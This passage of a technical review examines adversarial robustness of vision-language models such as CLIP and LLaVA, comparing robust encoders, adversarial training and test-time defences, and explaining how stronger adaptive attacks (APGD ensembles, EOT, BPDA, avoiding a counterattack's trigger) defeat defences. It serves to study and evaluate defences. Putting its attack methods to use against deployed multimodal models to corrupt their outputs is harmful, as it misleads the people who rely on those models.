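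The layer-replacement experiment probably has the same weakness, so the figure of 80.7% may be far too high. It also contrasts with an older result in *CARTL*, where classifiers that kept only their earliest robust layers and retrained the rest on ordinary data had almost no robustness left. Those were smaller networks of a different design, but the hybrids of FARE and CLIP also have robust early layers followed by ordinary later ones. A stronger attack on the hybrids would show whether robust early layers are enough to protect CLIP. If they are, a developer could protect a robust encoder by freezing only its first layers while fine-tuning the rest on ordinary data.

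Nie and colleagues also tested R-Adapt⁺ in LLaVA, on 300 COCO images, with an attack at 16/255 that tries to change one object in the picture. Without a defence, the model named the original object in 21.3% of its captions. R-Adapt⁺ raised this to 38.7% after training at 4/255 and to 85.3% after training at 16/255, with almost no loss on clean images. This attack was a much milder test than the APGD ensemble, under which an undefended LLaVA answered no question correctly at 8/255, half the budget used here.

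### Does staying close to CLIP limit robustness?

Malik and colleagues argue that FARE, Sim-CLIP and AdPO can make a model only so robust because they keep the encoder's output compatible with the original CLIP. This compatibility lets an existing model use the encoder, but in their view it rules out more robust ways of representing images. Their main evidence comes from encoders that other researchers adversarially pretrained on web-scale data without this requirement. These encoders kept a COCO score of up to 57.23 under the attack that reduced FARE-4 to 17.91.

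That comparison changes several things at once. The better encoders were adversarially trained on far more images and captions, while FARE was trained on two passes over ImageNet. Another encoder in the same tests was adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, with no requirement to stay near CLIP, and its score under attack was only 11.34, lower than FARE's. This shows that dropping the requirement isn't enough, but it doesn't refute the argument, because that encoder was also a smaller network and had never been trained on captions.

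TeCoA is a closer comparison because it used the same architecture, images and number of passes as FARE. Its vectors lie much farther from CLIP's, and LLaVA was no more robust with it than with FARE. This too is imperfect evidence, since the language model in those tests was trained on CLIP's vectors and not adapted to TeCoA's. Classification avoids this problem. On the 13 datasets outside ImageNet, the encoders trained at 4/255 averaged 31.9% (TeCoA) and 32.4% (FARE) accuracy under attack at that budget, so TeCoA's greater freedom to depart from CLIP's vectors did not make it more robust on these datasets.

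FARE matches CLIP's vectors for clean images, where CLIP works well, and not its vectors for adversarial images, so it need not copy CLIP's weakness. Matching the clean vectors strictly conflicts with robustness only if two clean images are very close together. Suppose two photographs differ by at most eight levels at every pixel and CLIP's vectors for them are 10 apart. The image halfway between them is within four levels of both, and any encoder must give it a vector at least 5 away from one of the two targets. Different photographs are almost never that similar.

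A milder conflict is likely, however. CLIP's clean vectors probably depend partly on fine detail that an attacker can erase or reverse within the budget, and no robust encoder can reproduce that part. The measured distances are consistent with this. FARE-4 is farther from CLIP than FARE-2 on clean images (an average squared distance of 47.6 compared with 32.7), but under attack it stays closer to CLIP's original vectors (81.9 compared with 103.9). The requirement to match those vectors therefore probably limits robustness, though by how much is unknown.

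The retest can't measure how much staying close to CLIP helps, partly because Malik and colleagues describe their FARE model in two ways. They call FARE a method for swapping an encoder into a finished model, but they also present the results as a comparison of encoders under LLaVA's standard two-stage training. If they trained LLaVA around FARE, the projector and language model could have adapted to almost any set of vectors, so staying close to CLIP would have served little purpose. A cleaner test would adversarially train two encoders on the same images for the same number of passes, using FARE's constraint to stay close to CLIP for only one of them, and then train a separate LLaVA around each.

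## Does robustness improve when it is trained in from the start or through the whole model?

An encoder trained on adversarial images throughout its pretraining on captioned web images protects a multimodal model much better than one fine-tuned for robustness afterwards. With the best-matched encoder, LLaVA scores about three times as high on captioning under 8/255 attacks as it does with FARE-4, and it does almost as well on clean images as with standard CLIP. Adversarial training of the whole multimodal model adds a smaller gain if the encoder is already robust, but with standard CLIP it damages the model and gives no protection.

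### Pretraining against an attacker

FARE and TeCoA start from a finished CLIP and make two passes over ImageNet. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead trained a new encoder, ΔCLIP, from scratch. They kept CLIP's task of matching images to captions but let an attacker alter the images first:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L_con(x + δ, y)

θ stands for the weights of the image encoder, x for a batch of images, y for their captions and L_con for CLIP's contrastive loss. PGD changes the images so that they match the wrong captions, and the weight update moves them back towards the right ones. The text encoder had ordinary training beforehand and stayed frozen.

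TeCoA compares each image only with ImageNet's class names. When training uses web captions instead, the perturbed image has to stay closer to its own caption, such as "a red kettle on a gas stove", than to thousands of others. The encoder therefore has to preserve details such as colour and setting, which class labels don't require.

Wang and colleagues used DataComp-1B, a web-scale collection of images, with equal shares of original and machine-written captions. They saved computation by doing most of the training on small images:

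| Stage | Image size | Images processed | PGD steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 |

The training run required about 18 billion gradient computations, counting one for each PGD step and one for each weight update. This is 640 times as many as FARE needs. The run took about four days on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

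ΔCLIP classified 60.0% of ImageNet images correctly under APGD at 4/255, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA-4 and 35.4% for FARE-4, even though only those two were trained on ImageNet. The gap was much larger on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photographs, where ΔCLIP scored 88.0% and FARE-4 scored 12.7%. But on the satellite images of EuroSAT, ΔCLIP scored 37.8% without an attack, compared with 61.4% for standard CLIP, and 5.0% under attack, which is worse than FARE-4. The web probably has many photographs of cars and few satellite images, so even training on this scale may not protect a model that a developer later adapts to an unusual kind of image.

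Wang and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 with ΔCLIP as its vision encoder and attacked it with the APGD ensemble. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO and percentage accuracy for VQAv2. For the last two rows, they also trained LLaVA itself on adversarial images.

| Model | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
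| FARE-4 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| ΔCLIP, LLaVA trained at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| ΔCLIP, LLaVA trained at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

With ΔCLIP alone, LLaVA kept 83% of its caption score under attacks at 4/255 and lost almost nothing on clean images. On TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, it scored 45.1%, compared with 46.1% with standard CLIP and 27.1% with FARE-4. Part of the advantage over FARE-4 may come from the network rather than its training, because ΔCLIP processes larger images and uses ViT-H, which has about twice as many parameters as FARE-4's ViT-L.

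Targeted attacks also became hard. Wang and colleagues tried to make the models output six chosen texts, on ten images each, using 5,000 steps of APGD with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They succeeded in 65.0% of attempts with FARE-4 and 3.3% (2 of 60) with the model in the last row. At that budget, the perturbed images for the adversarially trained LLaVA models seemed to contain visible fragments of the target text, which would mean the attack no longer relied on changes too small to notice.

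### Borrowing a robust classifier

Few developers can afford to pretrain an encoder this way, but they can download one. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) uses two encoders from AdvXL, an earlier project that built robust image classifiers. AdvXL trained them on adversarially perturbed web images, using CLIP's text encoder to embed the captions, and then fine-tuned them adversarially on ImageNet. *Robust-LLaVA* freezes these encoders and trains the rest of the model with LLaVA's ordinary two-stage procedure.

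Under the APGD ensemble at 4/255, the larger of the two models kept a COCO score of 76.59, compared with 35.14 for FARE-4. On clean images, it scored a little lower than FARE-4 on COCO (110.40 against 117.26) and read text worse, with a TextVQA accuracy of 24.34% against 33.40%. Robustness to an attacker's small changes evidently didn't extend to fog. From the mildest to the most severe simulated fog, the caption score fell by 57% with the AdvXL encoder and 84% with FARE-4, but only 14% with standard CLIP.

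Some multimodal models use several encoders to capture more detail. In a test in *Robust-LLaVA*, pairing a robust encoder with a standard one gave little protection. Under a single APGD run at 4/255, the COCO score was 93.21 with the robust AdvXL encoder alone, 12.35 with standard CLIP alone, and 18.07 with both. The language model receives vectors from both encoders, so the attacker only has to corrupt one set badly enough.

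### A test for choosing an encoder

Training a LLaVA around every candidate encoder would be expensive, so Malik and colleagues devised a cheap test in 2025, and the June 2026 study applied it to more networks. The test measures how well a robust encoder's vectors can stand in for CLIP's. For a robust encoder φ_r and CLIP's encoder φ_c, Malik and colleagues look for the matrix W that minimises the average over a set of images of:

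1 − cos( φ_c(x), W φ_r(x) )

Training updates only W, leaving both encoders unchanged, and takes six passes over the data. (The 2026 paper's appendix gives a squared distance instead of the cosine.) After training, Wφ_r can classify images as CLIP does, by comparing its vectors with those of captions. The final test measures its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255.

The test is less strict than FARE's loss. Suppose CLIP maps dogs to the vector (1, 0) and cats to (0, 1), and a robust encoder swaps them. FARE's loss would count this as a large error, but a W that swaps the two coordinates removes it completely. An encoder can therefore pass with vectors far from CLIP's, provided that a linear map can recover the content of CLIP's vectors from them. So using CLIP as the yardstick is consistent with Malik and colleagues' argument that staying close to CLIP limits robustness.

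A robust encoder can fail even when an attack barely changes its vectors. For example, an encoder trained only on ImageNet may represent a dog's breed strongly but its surroundings weakly. If W has to multiply the weak signal by ten to match CLIP, it also multiplies any change the attacker makes in that direction by ten.

In the 2025 version, the two AdvXL encoders kept between 40% and 85% accuracy under attack across six datasets, while encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone stayed below 60% on all of them. The 2026 version shows the same division. Malik and colleagues say the test predicts which encoders will work in a multimodal model, but the evidence for that is weak. Only three of the robust encoders compared were then used in LLaVA, two from AdvXL and one small ImageNet-only network. The test correctly ranked the AdvXL encoders above the small network, but ranking them by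 size or training data would have given the same result. The comparison also omits FARE and the encoders that did best in LLaVA. The test takes little enough compute to be worth running, but a developer shouldn't yet rely on it to choose between two good candidates.

### The June 2026 comparison

The best encoders in the 2026 study, AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, were adversarially pretrained on web images and captions but did not go through the final fine-tuning on ImageNet. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with each encoder on ordinary data. "Attacked" means attacked with the APGD ensemble at 8/255.

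| Encoder | Adversarial training data | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | None | 121.30 | 1.63 | 42.86 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 77.31 | 11.34 | 9.80 | 1.20 |
| FARE-4 | ImageNet, starting from CLIP | 108.69 | 17.91 | 31.00 | 5.66 |
| AdvXL-H | Web, then ImageNet | 106.33 | 43.90 | 20.96 | 8.12 |
| AdvXL-G | Web, then ImageNet | 108.42 | 45.30 | 22.64 | 9.42 |
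| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web | 120.31 | 53.14 | 38.98 | 16.44 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | Web | 122.66 | 57.23 | 42.26 | 17.76 |

AdvXLCLIP-L averaged 25.9% under attack across four sets of visual questions, against 14.2% for FARE-4. Both models have the same ViT-L/14 architecture as standard CLIP, so network size can't explain the difference. But on VizWiz, which consists of photographs and questions from blind people, AdvXLCLIP-L scored 23.04% under attack, slightly below FARE-4's 23.91%.

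Comparing AdvXLCLIP-H with AdvXL-H shows that the last training stage, on ImageNet, lowered the COCO score under attack by 13 points and halved clean accuracy on TextVQA. ImageNet's labels rarely depend on written words, so training an encoder on them last does little to preserve information about text. These results fit the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues that adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, as in TeCoA and FARE, makes an encoder overfit to that dataset.

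The results show that large and varied adversarial pretraining with captions works, and that ending with ImageNet training makes the encoder worse for this purpose. Malik and colleagues conclude that captions are the critical factor and that scale without them isn't enough, but their comparison doesn't separate captions from scale. Besides having no captions, the ImageNet-only network had far fewer training images and is the smallest network in the table. No encoder in the study was trained on adversarial web images without captions.

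Absolute scores from the three studies aren't directly comparable. FARE-4 scored 30.4 on COCO under attack at 8/255 in Wang and colleagues' tests and 17.91 in the 2026 study, which retrained it for larger images and attacked different samples. In the two studies led by Malik, targeted attacks on FARE-4 at 8/255 succeeded 12% of the time in 2025 but mostly succeeded in 2026, although both studies used the same number of steps, images and target texts. The 2025 study also trained the whole language model, while the 2026 study used LoRA. This difference seems to matter little when the encoder is robust, since LLaVA with AdvXL-G scored 47.12 on COCO under the ensemble with full training and 45.30 with LoRA.

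### Training the whole model on adversarial images

Adversarial pretraining protects the vectors that the language model receives but doesn't prepare the language model for the distortion that remains. Whole-model adversarial training does, by using the answer's loss for both attack and defence:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, p, y) ]

This is Mądry and colleagues' objective, with L as the sequence loss for the answer y to the prompt p. By default, Malik and colleagues use three PGD steps at 4/255 and apply them only in LLaVA's second stage, instruction tuning. They update the projector and the language model's LoRA matrices and keep the encoder frozen.

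Adversarial training failed when the encoder was standard CLIP. The average clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and average clean accuracy on visual questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the ensemble at 8/255, the model scored 1.26 on COCO and at or near zero on every question set. Even at 4/255, the budget used in training, its COCO score under a single APGD run fell from 12.86 to 4.12. Starting the adversarial training one stage earlier made no real difference.

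Malik and colleagues suggest that the training destabilises the link between image and language when the visual features are fragile. A simpler explanation is possible because the encoder is frozen. Suppose an attacker can alter a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a bus so that the encoder gives both almost the same vectors. The language model then can't tell them apart and will get at least one wrong, however long it trains. The only way to reduce the loss is to rely less on the image, which lowers accuracy on clean images. In an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues found that small networks under PGD training gave every digit the same label. LLaVA didn't go that far, since it could not have scored 77 on clean COCO images without using them.

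On this explanation, the failure is due more to the frozen, fragile encoder than to adversarial training. Malik and colleagues call a robust encoder a strict prerequisite. For that to be true, adversarial training would also have to fail when a fragile encoder is allowed to change, and there is some evidence that it does. Wang and colleagues let the encoder learn during this stage, at a twentieth of the base learning rate, and report that the attempt with standard CLIP produced "a completely crashed model". But they give no figures, and the encoder may have learned too slowly to become robust. FARE shows that CLIP's encoder can become fairly robust when the training concentrates on it.

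### What it adds to a robust encoder

Starting from AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training helped. The table gives averages over two captioning sets and four question sets.

| Test | Captions before | Captions after | Questions before | Questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.1 | 92.1 | 51.9% | 49.4% |
| Single APGD run, 8/255 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| APGD ensemble, 8/255 | 41.6 | 43.5 | 25.9% | 30.2% |

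For captions this is a poor trade-off, because the model lost 4.0 points on clean images and gained only 1.9 under the strongest attack. With 500 images per dataset, a gain that small could partly be chance. The gain on questions is more convincing, but it could still come from better guessing, since a model trained on damaged images may learn to rely on the wording of the question. The rise in F1 score from 83.4 to 84.8 on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the image, is evidence against this, because a model that ignored the image would not improve there.

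Wang and colleagues found a larger effect when they trained at the larger budget of 8/255. Adversarial training raised VQAv2 accuracy under attack at that budget from 41.1% to 52.4%, while the clean COCO score fell from 120.1 to 108.6. FARE causes roughly the same clean loss but gives far less protection.

The number of attack steps in training made little difference. Training with one PGD step gave a caption score of 42.1 under the ensemble, three gave 43.5 and five gave 42.7. One-step training didn't cause the sudden collapse that researchers have seen in classifiers, perhaps because training can't change the frozen encoder's loss surface to defeat a weak attack.

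The two groups disagree about whether to freeze the encoder. When Malik and colleagues let it train along with the rest of the model, the caption score under the ensemble dropped from 43.5 to 35.1. The damage grew with the strength of the test:

| Test | Encoder frozen | Encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| Single APGD run, 4/255 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| Single APGD run, 8/255 | 65.3 | 59.3 |
| APGD ensemble, 8/255 | 43.5 | 35.1 |

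Malik and colleagues infer that training must preserve the encoder's pretrained features. The pattern supports this inference and suggests why robustness is lost. Three PGD steps at 4/255 are a weak attack, and an encoder that adapts to it can stay robust against it while losing the wider robustness it gained from web-scale pretraining. Wang and colleagues updated their encoder and still saw improvement, but their low learning rate would have kept it close to its starting weights. They don't compare it with a frozen encoder, which might have done better.

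### Who can afford it

Whole-model training takes much less compute than pretraining but more than ordinary fine-tuning. With three PGD steps, each batch needs four gradient computations instead of one, each through a 7-billion-parameter language model. Wang and colleagues' five-step run took about a day and a half on 32 A5000 graphics cards. *Robust-LLaVA* had dismissed direct adversarial training of a multimodal model on the grounds that it would take too much compute and harm visual reasoning. In the 2026 results, it harmed visual reasoning only when the encoder was fragile.

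The larger obstacle for most developers is that a new encoder needs a language model trained to use it. FARE was designed to replace the encoder in an already trained LLaVA, but AdvXLCLIP-L requires repeating both stages of LLaVA's training. That is cheap for LLaVA-1.5 but not for a model whose developers spent far more on training it to process images. Someone who fine-tunes a public model for a clinic or a shop usually can't replace its encoder, so they depend on the original developer having chosen a robust one.

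### From LLaVA-1.5 to current models

All three studies use LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 design. Malik and colleagues also put AdvXLCLIP-L into OpenFlamingo-7B, where it beat standard CLIP and FARE-4 on every task. OpenFlamingo has a different language model, which receives image features through cross-attention, so the benefit doesn't depend on LLaVA's projector. But they report only the average of clean and attacked scores for this model, so it's unclear how much of the gain is robustness, and they didn't test whole-model adversarial training on it.

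The results should carry over best to models that keep a separate encoder frozen, as Gemma 3 does, since an attack still has to pass through the encoder. Qwen3-VL is a harder case because its developers train the encoder with all the other weights on ordinary data. If even adversarial updates reduced AdvXLCLIP-L's robustness, ordinary ones could reduce it more. Qwen3-VL also sends features from intermediate levels of the encoder to the language model, while adversarial pretraining on captions applies its loss to the final output, not to those levels. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no encoder to replace, so its developers would have to make the language model itself robust to altered pixels, either during pretraining or by adversarially training a model that starts out fragile. Both attempts at the second approach on LLaVA failed.

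## When does a failed attack show that a model is robust?

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the same attack would probably have succeeded on a fragile model. Attacks on multimodal models can also fail because they take too few steps, use an unsuitable loss, lose small gradients to rounding or are scored by a rule that misses some of the model's mistakes. The evidence is strongest when the evaluator accounts for every defence in the system and strengthens the attack until further effort no longer lowers the model's score. Several defences that looked strong under ordinary attacks have lost most of their apparent robustness under better ones.

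### One model, two tests

Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA with the FARE-4 encoder against two attacks, using the same weights and a perturbation budget of 8/255 for both. The model's average caption score over COCO and Flickr30k was 87.56 on clean images, 38.98 under a single APGD run and 13.03 under the APGD ensemble. It therefore seemed to keep 45% of its performance under the single run and 15% under the ensemble.

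Unlike the single run, the ensemble uses several reference captions instead of one, attacks the surviving images again, and switches to single precision for that later attack. The comparison changes all of these at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Even 13.03 is an upper bound, because the ensemble stops attacking an image once its score is low enough and doesn't search for the lowest possible score.

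The weaker test also distorts comparisons between models. The table gives average scores at 8/255 over the two captioning datasets and the four visual question answering datasets.

| Encoder | Captions, single run | Captions, ensemble | Questions, single run | Questions, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 5.06 | 1.09 | 12.48% | 0% |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | 30.26 | 11.18 | 21.77% | 13.12% |
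| FARE-4 | 38.98 | 13.03 | 25.92% | 14.19% |
| AdvXL-H | 54.72 | 32.93 | 25.76% | 21.28% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 64.10 | 41.57 | 32.53% | 25.92% |

On visual questions, FARE-4 and AdvXL-H look equally robust under the single run, but their scores differ by 7 points under the ensemble. On captions, AdvXLCLIP-L scores 1.6 times as high as FARE-4 under the single run and 3.2 times as high under the ensemble. A weak attack inflates the scores of less robust models by a larger factor, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every result.

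### Lost gradients

The smallest positive value that half precision can represent is about 0.00000006, and anything much smaller becomes zero. PGD and APGD use the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny entry should move its pixel as far as a large one. But if the entry has become zero, its sign is also zero and the pixel doesn't move.

Gradients are most likely to round to zero when the model is very confident. If p is the probability of the correct token, the loss −log p changes with that token's score at a rate of −(1 − p). At p = 0.9999999, this rate is −0.0000001. If a pixel changes the token's score at a rate of 0.01, the loss gradient for that pixel is −0.000000001, which half precision rounds to zero. The attack then fails because the model is confident, even if a small change to the image would fool it.

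An evaluator can keep gradients from vanishing by using single precision or by multiplying the loss by a large constant before computing the gradient. The evaluator can also use the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) loss, which measures the margin between the scores of the correct answer and the best wrong one. Its slope doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident. Malik and colleagues ran C&W attacks on their adversarially trained version of LLaVA and got results consistent with APGD's, so vanishing gradients are a less likely explanation for the model's robustness.

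The transfer tests also lack one of the usual signs of gradient masking, which is that attacks made on other models work better than attacks made on the model itself. At 8/255, LLaVA with FARE-4 scored 19.13 on COCO with adversarial images made on that model, and at least 96.62 with images made on other encoders. One would expect this pattern without masking, but it doesn't rule masking out.

The simplest check is to run the attack for more steps, as Schlarmann and Hein did with their targeted attacks on OpenFlamingo. A plot of robust accuracy against the number of steps would show whether accuracy had stopped falling, and making one for a small sample of images takes little compute.

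### Phi-3.5-Vision under two attacks

How robust Phi-3.5-Vision looks depends on the attacker's goal. In tests by Zini and colleagues at budgets between 0.05 and 0.20, the model withstood about 98% of targeted attacks but failed under at least 93% of untargeted ones.

Apart from errors by the language model that judged the descriptions, each untargeted success is an image that Phi-3.5-Vision describes wrongly. A better attack could only add to the total, so the untargeted figure is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. The targeted figure shows only that 50 steps of one encoder attack rarely produced the description of a randomly chosen second photograph.

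Even the 1.6% to 2.0% of targeted attacks that succeeded may have done so by coincidence. About 12% of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so roughly 1.4% of random pairs show two dogs, and the judge might accept the same short description for both. But the untargeted attack, with the same encoder and number of steps, changed nearly every description, so the encoder's gradients contain useful information. The targeted loss or the search is therefore a plausible cause of the targeted attack's failure.

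Zini and colleagues could narrow down why an attack failed by reporting how close each altered image's vectors came to the target's. If the distance hardly fell, the search failed. If it fell nearly to zero and the model's description of the image still didn't change, the loss was unsuitable, perhaps because it covered the wrong vectors. They had to adapt the attack to each model because some models expose intermediate layers and others only the final vectors. These differences in the attack could also affect the comparison between models.

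A judge can also make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose an attack changes the meaning of every description, but the judge misses 30% of the changes. The reported success rate is 70%, and a reader may conclude that the model withstood the other 30% of attacks. Fox and colleagues' lenient scoring of visual questions had this weakness. In an untargeted test, a strict judge makes the model look less robust because it counts harmless rewording as a successful attack. Checking a hundred or so judgements by hand would show which kind of error is more common.

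### Counterattacks on the incoming image

Some defences try to undo an attack when the model receives an image, rather than changing how the model is trained. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides these defences into test-time adaptation, which updates the model's parameters during testing, and training-free methods, which leave them unchanged.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, proposed a training-free defence for CLIP called test-time counterattacks (TTC). It relies on a side effect of attacks on CLIP's classification loss. For an image x, random noise n and image encoder f, Xing and colleagues measure how much the noise moves the image's vector:

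τ = ‖ f(x + n) − f(x) ‖ / ‖ f(x) ‖

When the noise is small, τ is usually lower for adversarial images than for clean ones. The attack has apparently moved the image to a place where CLIP's output is unusually stable. TTC uses this as follows:

1. It adds random noise of up to 4/255 and computes τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, it treats the image as clean and gives CLIP the noisy version.
3. If τ is below 0.2, it runs PGD for two steps, starting from the noise, to find a change δ of at most 4/255 that makes ‖ f(x + δ) − f(x) ‖ as large as possible.
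4. It averages the starting noise and the results of the two steps, with 87% of the weight on the last one, and gives CLIP the image with this average change.

The method needs no label. It assumes that the attack has put the image's vector in the wrong place, so moving the vector far from there will often restore the correct answer.

Xing and colleagues tested TTC on 16 classification datasets. Under ten steps of PGD at 1/255, it raised average accuracy from 2.70% to 39.17% and lowered clean accuracy from 61.51% to 59.75%. At 4/255, with five counterattack steps, it raised accuracy under attack from 0.09% to 20.63% and lowered clean accuracy to 55.99%.

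The attacker in these tests knew CLIP's weights but not that TTC would alter the image. Xing and colleagues also tested encoders they had fine-tuned with TeCoA and FARE on TinyImageNet, a small dataset, and these averaged 26.54% and 20.00% at 1/255. But the attacker knew the whole system in those tests, so TTC's higher score doesn't show that it protects CLIP better than fine-tuning does.

Part of the gain also reflects accuracy no better than guessing. On PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes, undefended CLIP scored 52.0% on clean images, which is about chance, and 0.1% under attack. With TTC, it scored 52.9% under attack. A defence that scrambled the image could do as well, yet this dataset accounts for 3.3 points of the 36.5-point average gain.

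Xing and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for earlier test-time defences have defeated them. They describe such an attack on TTC, in which the attacker's loss includes an approximation of the counterattack, but give no results for it. An attacker might also be able to avoid the counterattack, because TTC switches it off when τ reaches 0.2. If an adversarial image lacked the unusual stability, TTC would add only random noise, which alone raised accuracy at 1/255 from 2.70% to just 3.86%. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) extends the method by using several views of each image to guide the counterattack.

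### Averaging over randomness

Against a random defence, an attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which looks for a perturbation that works well on average over the defence's random draws. If the defence adds random noise n to the image, the attacker maximises:

E[ L(θ; x + δ + n, p, y) ]

E is the average over the noise. At every step, the attacker draws m samples of noise, computes the gradient for each and follows the mean:

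g = (1/m) Σᵢ ∇ L(θ; x + δ + nᵢ, p, y)

Suppose the gradient for one pixel value averages 0.2 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a single draw gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging four draws raises this to 66%, 25 draws to 84% and 100 draws to 98%. PGD relies on those signs, so an attack with few draws can fail because it often moves pixels the wrong way. More draws reduce these errors, but using 25 draws takes 25 times as much computation per step.

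If a defence's random operation is also non-differentiable, the attacker can combine EOT with BPDA. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses both against a defence that shifts its input by a random whole number of positions. At each step, the attack averages the gradient over ten random shifts, using BPDA to approximate the gradient through each shift.

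EOT also helps attacks on models that answer in text survive defences. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a dedicated defence weakened every attack tested, but adding EOT substantially raised the attacks' success against that defence, as well as against JPEG compression and blur. An evaluator who prepares an attack without accounting for compression or blur can therefore overestimate the safety of a system that applies them to its images.

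### Adaptive tests of CLIP's defences

*R-TPT* (2025) introduced a test-time defence that other papers often use for comparison. It adjusts the vectors of CLIP's text prompt for each image, using up to 64 altered views of that image. Its accuracy under attack was 41.0% with 64 views and 40.0% with 16. In tests reported in *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), R-TPT scored 81.6% under attack on Caltech101 photographs, while undefended CLIP scored 5.0%.

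The results change greatly when the attack takes the defence into account. *T-VSS* (2026) computed the gradient through both the random views and the adjustments that the defence makes at test time. It applied this attack to R-TPT, its own defence and the defence in *TTP* (2025), which pads images to detect attacks and adapts the model to those it finds. With CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder, all three defences scored below 8% on flower species and on DTD, a texture dataset.

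Two other papers report much better results for their own defences. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) introduces CLBP and tests it using EOT with four draws per step. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) introduces DBD and tests it with BPDA and EOT. The table gives accuracy in per cent under each paper's adaptive attack.

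| Defence | Who ran the test | Caltech101 | DTD | Flowers102 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | T-VSS's developers | – | Below 8 | Below 8 |
| TTP | T-VSS's developers | – | Below 8 | Below 8 |
| T-VSS | T-VSS's developers | – | Below 8 | Below 8 |
| R-TPT | CLBP's developers | 45.80 | 12.77 | – |
| CLBP | CLBP's developers | 73.14 | 28.72 | – |
| DBD | DBD's developers | 94.24 | – | – |

CLBP's developers conclude that misleading gradients don't explain its advantage, but four draws are too few to settle that. In another of their tests, lengthening the search from one independent PGD restart to eight reduced CLBP's accuracy from 85.2% to 54.9% on pet breeds and from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD. Accuracy fell with every increase in restarts, so eight may not have been enough.

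Luck may account for part of that fall. If a randomised defence classifies an image correctly 95% of the time, it will be right eight times in a row only 66% of the time, even if the attack has no effect. An evaluator can measure the effect of luck by giving the defence each clean image eight times. But a real attacker can also benefit from luck if the system lets them submit the same image repeatedly.

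DBD's 94.24% accuracy needs an independent test. Xing and colleagues measured undefended CLIP at 85.66% on clean Caltech101 images, although a different version of CLIP or a different test set could explain the gap. DBD is meant to use the direction of an attack's effect as a clue to the right answer, so an attack that leaves a clear clue could raise its accuracy. An adaptive attacker would try to avoid leaving one. Because an attacker can leave the image unchanged, if DBD's accuracy were higher under attack than on clean images, the attack would have failed to find the worst case.

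The T-VSS test is the most convincing of these because its developers' own defence failed along with the others. But it covers only two datasets, and all of these experiments use CLIP as a classifier.

### Noise and prompts in LLaVA

Malik and colleagues tried a simpler random defence on LLaVA with standard CLIP, adding uniform or Gaussian noise to each image before the model processed it. Under the APGD ensemble, the noise raised scores from near zero to levels comparable to those of models with robust encoders, and it hardly changed the clean scores. The improvement persisted when they added EOT to the attack, with a noise range that covered the defence's.

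Noise seems to help by partly undoing the attack's effect on the encoder's output. Without noise, the cosine similarity between the vectors of an attacked image and its clean original averaged 0.53. With strong noise, it rose to 0.71. In the adversarially trained model, the similarity was about 0.95 at every noise level, so noise had little to undo.

Malik and colleagues found that noise moves the vectors of adversarial images more than those of clean images, while TTC relies on noise moving them less. The strength of the noise probably explains the difference, since Xing and colleagues also saw adversarial images become disproportionately unstable once the noise was strong enough. The attacks also differed, with one using LLaVA's sequence loss and the other CLIP's classification loss.

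Malik and colleagues state that the noise defence's gains don't extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and they recommend it only as a practical black-box defence. By "black-box" they mean that the attacker has the model's weights and gradients but doesn't know what the user does to the image. This limit is hard to reconcile with their EOT result, because an attacker who knows the weights and the range of the noise lacks only the particular random draw. One possible explanation is that a stronger EOT attack, with more draws or more steps, would lower the scores further.

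Changing the prompt protects LLaVA much less. In 2024, Bhagwatkar and colleagues reported that rewording the prompt made undefended models more robust, based on a single APGD run. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with the ensemble and four changes to the prompt: a warning that the image might be adversarial, a statement that it certainly was, a random string and a random sentence. The gains were marginal with standard CLIP and somewhat larger with a robust encoder, probably because the robust encoder still gave the language model usable information about the image.

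*PDA* (2026) reports on a defence that asks the model a question in several forms and combines the answers. On VQAv2, the defence raised accuracy under PGD at 2/255 from 45% to 75%. EOT attacks that averaged over the forms reduced the defended accuracy to 70% at worst.

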